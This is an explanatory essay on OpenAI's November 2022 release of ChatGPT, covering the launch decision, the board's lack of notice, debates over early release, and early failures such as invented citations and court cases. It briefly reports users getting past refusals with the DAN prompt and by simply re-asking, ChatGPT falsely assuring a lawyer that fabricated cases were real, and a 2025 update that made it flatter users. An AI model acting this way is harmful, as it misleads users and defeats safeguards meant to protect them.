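# OpenAI's release of ChatGPT as a "research preview" in November 2022

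## How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT in November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, put it on the web on 30 November 2022 for anyone to use for free. The company called it a "research preview", meaning an early version offered without guarantees to collect feedback. A million people tried it within five days. People still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released it when it did. Critics say the launch started a commercial race in a technology that nobody yet knew how to make reliable. Defenders say the public and governments needed to encounter the technology early, while it was still fairly weak.

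OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It later added a for-profit arm because training large models cost more than donors would give, but the nonprofit's board kept control. In late 2022 the company had around 300 staff, and Microsoft was its main backer. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) put its projected loss for the year at $544.5 million, against revenue of just under $30 million. Sam Altman was chief executive and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was president.

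### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a large language model that OpenAI had trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training can write plausible text and answer questions, but it does not reliably do what a user wants. OpenAI corrected for this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, explained in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that a large group of people read prompts and responses and said which response they preferred. OpenAI combined their judgements into one training run, which made the model more likely to give the kind of answer people had preferred.

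The raters looked for general qualities, such as truthfulness. They also looked for behavior specific to conversation, such as asking a follow-up question when a request is unclear and not pretending to be a person. According to Leike, the model came to use the stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" because the raters ranked it highly, not because anyone wrote it in.

Very little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new in November 2022. In January, OpenAI had released InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned from the same base model by a similar method, and software developers had been able to build on the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, the co-founder who championed the chatbot, told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors. OpenAI had added some conversational training data, which helped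 more than the team expected, and a plain web page with a text box. People who had never written code could now use the model and correct it by replying. Because the underlying model was not new, OpenAI's staff believed the release was safe and would be small.

### The decision

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* traces the conversational format to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. In early 2022, a team began work on a general chatbot. Kahn reported that the chatbot was first meant to improve the language models, since conversation gives steady feedback on whether the model has done well.

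Testers were lukewarm. Brockman told Kahn that people did not know what to talk to the chatbot about. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use it. The Verge's interviewees remembered about 50 testers, all friends and family, of whom roughly one in ten used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, kept it open for 12 to 16 hours at a stretch. The two accounts probably describe separate rounds of testing. Either way, the signs of demand were easy to miss, and the staff had a reason to overlook them. GPT-4, the next and much stronger model, had finished training in about August 2022, and Brockman said that once a new model exists, the staff see only flaws in the old one.

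That autumn OpenAI shelved the chatbot. Altman and his colleagues turned to specialised alternatives, according to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). These were chatbots for professionals in particular fields, and Kahn reported that they ran into trouble partly because OpenAI lacked the right data to train them. In November the company revived the original chatbot because, Forbes reported, the alternatives had failed to catch on internally and outside tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity in AI. Brockman described the revival to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary".

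In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reported that OpenAI's executives heard a rumour that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, was about to launch a chatbot. By her account, this led them to release a GPT-3.5 version instead of waiting for GPT-4, and they gave their staff two weeks to do it. She also reported that Anthropic had no imminent release planned, having chosen to hold back its own chatbot, Claude.

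OpenAI employees who spoke to The Verge in late 2024 did not mention Anthropic in their account of the release. They recalled that the team debated the timing on the merits. OpenAI already had GPT-4, which was an obvious reason to build the chatbot on that better model. Others wanted more polish, especially since Meta had just withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, which had generated false research. Schulman pushed for an early release and Altman backed him. Both believed that people should get access to AI quickly, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two researchers on the project, called Schulman's the deciding vote. He had also argued against narrowing the product to a tool for meetings or coding. About two weeks before the end of November, he set the launch for November 30.

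Both versions may be true. Schulman may have wanted the early date on principle while the executives above him agreed to it out of fear of Anthropic, and The Verge itself cites a New York Times report that some team members worried about competitors getting to market first. An email from the time also gives Hao's account some support. On 1 October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about a different plan, to release a small language model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does", and argued that it would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email, which Willison reproduces, came out in a lawsuit in 2026. It isn't about ChatGPT, but it shows that eight weeks before the launch Altman saw releases partly as a way of getting in ahead of others.

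Insiders have named other motives, most of them ordinary. One was to get feedback from users. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on a podcast from OpenAI (2025) that there is always a question whether two more weeks would produce a better model, and that he was glad the team had not taken them. The team launched ChatGPT without a record of past conversations, though it guessed that people would want one, and that was the first thing users asked for. The approaching holidays were also a deadline. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host and a former employee, recalled that anything not released by a certain point in November tended to wait until February. Turley told The Verge that the plan was to release the chatbot, go home, and look at the results after the break.

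Brockman had a more technical purpose. He expected GPT-4 to be the model that mattered, and he wanted the systems for serving a chatbot to the public to get some real use before GPT-4 arrived in March. Kahn raised the possibility that the launch helped OpenAI, which was in the middle of a large fundraising round. The company called the timing coincidental, and little besides the timing suggests otherwise. OpenAI expected only tens of thousands of users, so it would not have counted on this launch to impress investors.

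### Testing before the launch

Most of the system existed by the time Schulman set the date, Kim told The Verge, but it had not been tested for security weaknesses. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the next two weeks on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. According to Leike, everyone at OpenAI tried to break the model, and outside groups did the same. Trusted users had early access and sent comments. Schulman said testers had been trying earlier versions for some months.

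Schulman's main worry was that ChatGPT made things up. But InstructGPT and other language models with the same fault were already available, so he and his colleagues reasoned that ChatGPT was fit for release as long as it did better than those. Before the launch they confirmed that it seemed "a bit more factual and safe", based on what Schulman called "our limited evaluations". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the testing did turn up unwanted outputs, but that GPT-3.5 would also generate all of them. She said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

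Releasing a model slightly better than a tolerable one adds little danger per answer, but this reasoning leaves out how many answers the model gives and who reads them. Earlier versions had gone mostly to developers, who knew what they were dealing with, and comparing outputs cannot measure what happens when the general public relies on them. OpenAI's testers had no particular reason to study that, because they expected few users. According to Brockman, the company waited six months after finishing GPT-4 before releasing it.

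Mark Chen, then a researcher and now OpenAI's research chief, recalled on the company's podcast two and a half years later that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist at the time, did a last check on the evening before the launch. Sutskever asked the model ten tough questions and found the answers acceptable on "maybe only" five, which Chen said left a real decision to make that night. In Chen's account, the doubt was about whether anyone would be impressed, and he did not suggest that Sutskever thought the model dangerous. At about the same hour, the team changed the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT.

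### Expectations and results

OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a few tweets from Altman, who called it "an early demo" with many limitations. Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the release, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes. Those who did notice had a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge described a poll on the company's internal chat in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues thought it wildly optimistic. Hao reported that the engineers prepared server capacity for 100,000 users.

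Users in Japan overwhelmed the site within hours, while the team in California slept. The next day, Turley first thought the dashboard must be broken. On the third day he was sure the craze would die off, but by the fourth he had changed his mind. Within five days of the release, Brockman announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users. The company still did not quite believe in its success, and Mayne remembered Altman telling staff at the Christmas party that interest would fade, as it usually does on the internet.

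The rate of growth after that is less certain. Analysts at the bank UBS used web traffic data for January 2023 to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months, which is the figure most people repeat. The Verge put the number at more than 30 million at the same point. The two may have counted users differently, but even the lower figure is 300 times the capacity that the engineers had prepared.

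The service kept failing under the load. OpenAI ran out of processors to run the model and connections to its databases, and Brockman recalled that the login system became a major bottleneck. Engineers brought in more efficient code from the research side so that the same machines could do more work. When the site was down, visitors saw an apology with a short poem written by an older OpenAI model. The company relied on this page through the winter break so that staff could take some time off.

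Each exchange with the chatbot also cost OpenAI "single-digit cents," by Altman's estimate. In February 2023 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus, a subscription at $20 a month, and kept a limited free version. Turley later said he had to introduce the subscription because of the outages. In an interview that Willison excerpts, he explained that he chose the price in a hurry, after asking users on the chat service Discord four standard pricing questions. In 2026 Brockman said that a billion people used ChatGPT each week.

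### What the board knew

The nonprofit's board existed to hold the company to its mission, and the launch later became a standard example of how poorly that worked. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, was a director from 2021 until late 2023. She left after she and three others dismissed Altman and he returned within days. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that the board had received no notice of the release: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and obviously knew, so her complaint concerns the outside directors, whose job was to check on those three.

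Toner repeated the charge under oath two years later, in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The court heard Toner's testimony by video in May 2026, and press accounts of it differ on how she first learned of the release. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that the board found out through social media, and Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, mention screenshots on Twitter. According to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first became aware of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. She did not hear the news from Altman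 in any of these accounts. She also testified that it had not surprised her, since she was used to the board being poorly informed.

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that she and the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that something so large had happened without anyone telling them. It was the first worry about Altman that she raised internally, and the directors discussed it in a board meeting, according to Field (2026). If the outside directors did not know about the launch beforehand, the complaint must have come afterwards, though Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* could give the impression that the board objected while the launch was still in preparation.

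Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him. While on OpenAI's board, she hid from her fellow directors that he was the father of the first two until the press reported it (The Verge, 2026). She was at first a plaintiff alongside Musk and dropped out before the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But she also sent Altman a warm message when the board dismissed him in 2023, and he testified that he valued her advice. Her testimony is not needed to establish that the outside directors had no warning. Toner had said so publicly two years before the trial, and Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, also testified that Altman had not told the board of the decision, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. There is less support for Zilis's claim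 that every director was extremely concerned.

OpenAI has responded mostly by playing down the event. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman since Altman's return, told Bloomberg (2024) that he was disappointed to see Toner revisit these issues, and cited an independent review that found concerns about product safety did not drive Altman's dismissal. That finding does not address whether the directors should have heard about ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024), Taylor and a fellow director, the economist Larry Summers, addressed this in a second reply, writing that ChatGPT had been a research project on a model already available for eight months. Altman said at the trial that he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so",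 according to DW.

Taylor and Summers have a point. A chief executive who expects tens of thousands of people to try a new interface for an existing model might well not think to tell the board, and low expectations explain the omission better than a wish to hide anything. But in his email of 1 October, Altman raised another planned release with the same board in advance and promised to discuss it at the next meeting, so he did regard some launches that autumn as the directors' concern. Toner objected that he alone chose which launches to bring to them.

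The trial did not settle the matter. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge accepted the verdict the same day.

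## The arguments for releasing early and for holding back

OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT, but the company had a general argument for releasing models to the public early, which it has continued to make. Anthropic had acted on the opposite argument some months before, when it held back its own chatbot. Others in the field think neither choice mattered much, because developers could already use the underlying model and somebody would soon have put a similar one in a chat window.

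### Iterative deployment

In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems. The policy rests on claims about testing, society and risk, any of which could be true without the others.

One argument for releasing early is that real use exposes faults that a company's own tests miss. Mark Chen said on OpenAI's podcast in July 2025 that a company can "deliberate in a vacuum" about how people will respond to a model, but that nothing substitutes for releasing it. He also thought there was no single level of ability at which a model becomes useful to everyone. On that view, a company waiting for its model to be ready has no obvious point at which to release it. Chen thought the doubts on the eve of the launch showed how badly insiders judge how newcomers will respond, because people who work on a model every day stop noticing what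 would impress someone new to it.

One of the podcast's examples, a spring 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, also counts against the claim. A small share of heavy users complained, most people noticed nothing, and OpenAI published an explanation within about two days. So outsiders caught a problem that the company's tests had missed. But Chen said the flattery itself came from user feedback, since RLHF favoured answers that earned a thumbs-up and people like praise. Critics of the policy also object that when a company relies on the public to find faults, the public is exposed to them first.

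One argument for releasing early is that people need time to adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published three months after the launch, argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, so that people and institutions could see for themselves what the technology does, adjust the economy and write rules. People find it hard to prepare for something they have only read about. A legislator who has watched a chatbot invent a court case, for example, will probably ask better questions about later systems.

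Exposure may not lead to much preparation, however. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and that "not much about the world changed". Three years after ChatGPT, it wrote, most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

Advocates of early release argue that small steps keep the stakes low. Nick Turley compared OpenAI's older launches to hardware, where a company ships rarely and has to get it right the first time. Since ChatGPT, he said, releases have been more like software, with OpenAI updating the model often, at a pace the world can keep up with, and withdrawing whatever doesn't work. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo competitors' response to it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed an "unsafe race" among the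 possible harms of deployment, and said it would change its plans if the harms came to outweigh the benefits.

These claims also conflict. OpenAI learns more from a release when more people use it, but wider use also makes any mistakes more consequential. ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than earlier models but reached a far larger audience. OpenAI therefore received plenty of feedback, but the release was not the low-stakes trial it had planned.

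### Anthropic's decision on the first Claude

In March 2023, as it opened Claude to customers, Anthropic said it had trained the chatbot's first version in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. It said it began deploying Claude only after the gap between its model and those already available to the public had narrowed.

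Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the decision to wait on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, NDTV reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company released a chatbot, the race had begun anyway and Anthropic saw no further reason to wait. He estimated that "probably the world gained a few months", but called the decision "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

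A less flattering explanation is that Claude wasn't ready. Anthropic didn't launch it until March 2023, although by Amodei's reasoning it was free to do so from 30 November. A small company may well have lacked the servers and staff to run a public service. But Anthropic's researchers had published a paper in April 2022 about a chat assistant trained with RLHF, and paid workers had held long conversations with it. The standard for a "research preview" was also low, as OpenAI soon showed. Anthropic probably had a model good enough to show people in 2022, but not the business to support it. Amodei's motive could still have played a part, but the sacrifice was smaller than it looks from 2026. Nobody in the summer of 2022, including OpenAI, knew how large a market Anthropic was giving up.

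The main reply to Anthropic is that one company's restraint achieves little if others don't share it. Anthropic's restraint may even have backfired, since a rumour about Claude helped to hurry OpenAI into its launch. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI had at one point considered releasing its chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He thinks they might have avoided the escalation by pressing governments to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

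Holding back also has drawbacks for everyone outside the company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained about this in February 2023, writing of an unreleased music model, "The future is here – and it's locked up in a datacenter". In the passage, which Willison (2023) quoted, Clark wrote that small groups of people were experimenting with such systems and were afraid to use the power they had. Altman has since made a political version of the point. SiliconANGLE reported in 2026 that he worried about people so frightened of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which the reporter took as a reference to Amodei.

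### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, publicly compared the two companies' choices in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments can tell whether a company or another state means what it says about AI. Its answer is to look for costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through.

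The paper distinguished four kinds of costly signal. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink costs that it has factored in from the start. It can also accept installment costs, which it incurs later, or reducible costs, which it incurs up front and may offset over time.

In March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, a long document about the model's risks. The paper *Decoding Intentions* argues that the ChatGPT launch overshadowed the card as a sign of commitment to safety. It credits Anthropic with bearing an installment cost, since delaying the release of Claude meant giving up revenue it would not get back. According to the paper, the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", a line quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power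 struggle*.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A signal works only if people notice it, and few people outside the industry knew in 2022 that Claude existed. The company also has to give something up, and Anthropic did so by waiting only if Claude was close to ready. The paper is more convincing about OpenAI, since a careful document will not persuade many people if the company has just released its most popular product on two weeks' notice.

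Altman objected, but mostly on other grounds. Futurism, drawing on a New York Times report, described an email in which he said the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company. He added that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. He also complained that Toner seemed to disparage OpenAI's safety work and praise Anthropic's. This is a reasonable complaint about a director's duties, but it does not address her point about corner-cutting. Toner told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things better.

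The quarrel then became part of the board crisis. Toner told the TED AI podcast that Altman lied to other directors to get her removed, while they were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him, Hetzner reported. Altman called his own conduct "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, according to The Decoder.

### Whether others would soon have done the same

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT contained little new science and that Google, Meta and several start-ups had very similar technology. At OpenAI, Schulman said something similar about benchmark results, as did Taylor and Summers when they defended Altman against Toner.

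Several other chatbots were public or nearly public in 2022. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to anyone in the United States in August, the same month Google began letting people sign up for limited demonstrations of LaMDA, its conversational model. Two of LaMDA's creators had left Google to found Character.AI, whose site opened to the public in September and lets users talk to invented personalities. DeepMind, Google's sister company, described a chatbot called Sparrow that month but did not release it. Anthropic also had a chatbot, Claude.

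The list shows that the technology was widespread, but it also undermines the conclusion that ChatGPT changed little. BlenderBot 3 had been on the web for almost four months without causing a comparable reaction. ChatGPT was free, worked for almost any request and was good enough that people came back to it. Firms had kept their better systems private or restricted, so most of the public had never used one.

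A more defensible version of the argument concerns timing. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might still have released a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Amodei thinks that Anthropic's delay gave the world a few extra months. Both points suggest that ChatGPT sped things up by months rather than years. If so, the dispute is partly about how much a few months mattered. A supporter of iterative deployment could add that if OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the first model people encountered would have been considerably stronger.

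AI companies have since written the same kind of reasoning into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The rationale is that one more such model adds little danger. OpenAI's team reasoned similarly in 2022 when they compared ChatGPT with the models already available. But every company can point to a competitor, so standards can fall a long way through steps that each look small.

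### How OpenAI's position has moved

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of the launch, Altman called the original ChatGPT a "bumbling preview". He wrote that he was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before, according to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). He also reposted his 2022 predictions that AI would first talk with people, then carry out tasks for them and finally discover new knowledge. He said he did not know how to write such a forecast for the next four years, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).

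The same day, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider it "imperative" to build smarter AI, but they want to limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may outstrip people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI proposes setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower scores are better). The Chinese news site ifeng reported that GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 on the company's scale and that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scores 0.76.

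In 2022 OpenAI released a model and learned from what happened, whereas in their essay Altman and Brockman ask for evidence before the next step, which largely reverses the burden of proof. The company had already acted in that spirit in September 2026, when, according to Kanchwala, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman also accept much of Anthropic's old worry about competition. They wrote that the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and they want shared standards so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

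The change is less sudden than the anniversary made it look. OpenAI had already said in *Governance of superintelligence*, from May 2023, that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair worry until OpenAI commits to numbers, since it can revise its limits upward. As recently as April 2026, Tech Brew reported Altman's remark that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff".

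None of this settles whether OpenAI was right in 2022, because the essay is about far stronger systems. One can favour limits on those and still think GPT-3.5 was the right model to start with. The disagreement about the launch comes down to three questions of fact: whether ChatGPT was ready for the people who actually used it, whether its release sped up the race or rivals would have moved at much the same pace without it, and whether society and governments used the early warning to adapt.

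## What went wrong in ChatGPT's first months

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it listed the chatbot's limitations, starting with the fact that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2022 Altman called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important. Much of what went wrong over the following months was on OpenAI's list. Whether ChatGPT was ready for release therefore depends on whether a warning was enough protection for users, and whether more preparation would have made the failures rarer.

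### Why ChatGPT invented sources

A large language model learns from its training text which sentences are likely. Likely sentences are often false, especially when they concern facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave the example of a sentence about what a named woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. People often write such sentences, so a good language model has to treat them as likely, even though any it makes up will almost certainly be false.

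Kalai and Vempala proved a minimum for how often language models hallucinate, even when the training text contains no errors. By an old statistical result, the Good-Turing estimate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text is roughly how often new text will contain a fact that the training text lacked. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things occur, gives about that much of its probability to claims that were not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the true claims from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The rate of hallucination is therefore at least the share of facts that appear once, minus a term for poor calibration and two others that are usually small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should invent at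 least about 20% of the birthdays it gives.

A published book or article is usually mentioned in many places, such as other papers' bibliographies and library indexes, so the minimum rate of invented references is low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there was "no inherent statistical necessity" for models to invent titles. They suggested that a model may lack the capacity to store every title, and that looking facts up in a database while writing would help. OpenAI had already tried web search with WebGPT, but the first ChatGPT could not search the web.

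Human feedback did not stop ChatGPT from giving incorrect answers. OpenAI's launch post explained that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had no "source of truth" to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Example answers written by people could also mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows and the writer may know more. When a model learns to copy confident answers without having the facts behind them, it learns to guess.

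Developers' tests encourage guessing too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pointed out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing someone's birthday than by admitting it doesn't know. The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, also proved that a model's error rate after the first stage of training is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid, apart from some correction terms. It proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored so that they stop penalising uncertainty, which OpenAI could not have finished with two more weeks before the release.

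### How often it happened

ChatGPT often cited works that did not exist. In April 2023, William Walters, a librarian, and Esther Wilder, a sociologist, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year university courses. They asked for at least five scholarly sources per paper and then searched for every work cited. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. Among GPT-3.5's real references, 43% had a substantive error such as a wrong date or page number, so only about a quarter of its references were both real and correct.

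These rates are a poor guide to how the model handled ordinary questions, because the prompt asked for references, which it produced badly. They also vary widely by subject. Across six earlier studies that Walters and Wilder reviewed, ChatGPT had invented 51% of 732 references, ranging from 17% in one medical study to 94% in a geography study. Still, asking for sources was not unusual, and the invented ones often named real journals, so they looked right at first glance.

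If OpenAI had waited to launch the chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have cut the rate of invented references on this test by about two-thirds. But most users would not have had the improvement in March, because GPT-4 was still available only to paying subscribers in August 2023.

Less than a week after the launch, moderators at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The answers looked good and took almost no effort to produce, and many of the people posting them could not or did not check them. Moderators counted thousands of these answers, and judging one often required a detailed read by someone who knew the subject, according to Spiria's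 *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022). The ban was still in place in July 2026, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) prohibited all generative AI in posts, even for rewording one's own answer.

OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could give wrong answers, in almost the same words that Stack Overflow's moderators later used. The warning did little to help Stack Overflow, because the people who had to deal with those answers had not chosen to use ChatGPT.

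### Invented cases in court

The best-known early failure came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a routine injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research without understanding that it could make cases up, and his firm filed a brief that relied on six judicial opinions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered yes. Walters and Wilder cite several studies in which ChatGPT gave equally unreliable answers about its own references, so newcomers could not verify a reference by asking ChatGPT, though that was the obvious way to check.

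The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He penalized them because they had stood by the cases for about a month and a half. The law firm Steptoe noted that Castel said he would not have punished them if they had admitted the mistake at once. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel wrote that the other side "wastes time and money in exposing the deception" and that the court loses time as well.

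Lawyers did not stop after that publicity. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,398. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, put the total on 10 October at 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. The database therefore grew by roughly five entries a day for most of 2026.

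Hicks (2026) pointed out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most entries involve people representing themselves. But Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 up to mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025 and four in 2023. Some entries involve judges too. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on AI. It also suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

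The total doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. It also rises when more people use AI or when judges look harder for invented material. ChatGPT isn't responsible for all of the entries. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some name products made for lawyers.

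Letting models look things up has reduced hallucination but not ended it. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In psychiatry, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, published in November 2025, found that GPT-4o invented about a fifth of its references. Of the 141 real ones, 36% had errors in the DOI, the code that identifies an article online. These figures describe models that are now well behind the best, but the court filings suggest that the problem has survived into late 2026, at least for people who do not check. Delaying the release in 2022 could have made invented sources rarer, but not rare enough for lawyers to safely skip checking them.

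### Bias and safeguards

On 4 December 2022, Steven Piantadosi, who runs a language research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, posted several of ChatGPT's answers on Twitter. He had asked for a short program to decide, based on race and sex, whether someone would be a good scientist. The Story Exchange reported that the program approved only white men. Alba (2022), in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, wrote that it approved "White or Asian men". Both descriptions may be accurate, since Piantadosi said the output varied. The Intercept (2022) reported that another program, meant to determine whether a person should be tortured, gave the answer yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

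It is unknown how often ordinary users encountered such offensive output. ChatGPT usually refused plain requests for it, and Piantadosi got his results by asking for a program or a table. But when a reporter for The Intercept asked for code to identify risky air travellers, the chatbot sometimes refused on the grounds that such a program would be discriminatory, then produced the same code when he just asked again.

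Altman replied to Piantadosi's thread, suggesting he give the answer a "thumbs down", the button for reporting bad responses. OpenAI also changed the chatbot, and within days it was answering that race and sex were not appropriate grounds for judging a scientist. Piantadosi told Alba that the problem needed a serious look at the model's design, training data and goals, and that the company was leaving users to fix it. In February 2023 OpenAI promised to work on "glaring and subtle biases", Bass reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* (2023).

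OpenAI had warned in its launch post that ChatGPT would sometimes "exhibit biased behavior", and a notice on the site gave much the same warning, according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022). More testing would probably have caught the example about scientists, since one academic found it within four days, but testing would not have removed the associations in the training text that produced the example. Piantadosi objected to blaming the text alone, because engineers also choose how to build and test a model and companies choose how to release it. That objection is fair, and of these choices, OpenAI could most easily have changed the release.

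Users also competed publicly to get ChatGPT to produce content it was supposed to refuse, some using a prompt called DAN, and OpenAI repeatedly patched the gaps. Vice reported that some users succeeded within hours of the release, though OpenAI had warned at launch that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

### The workers who labelled toxic text

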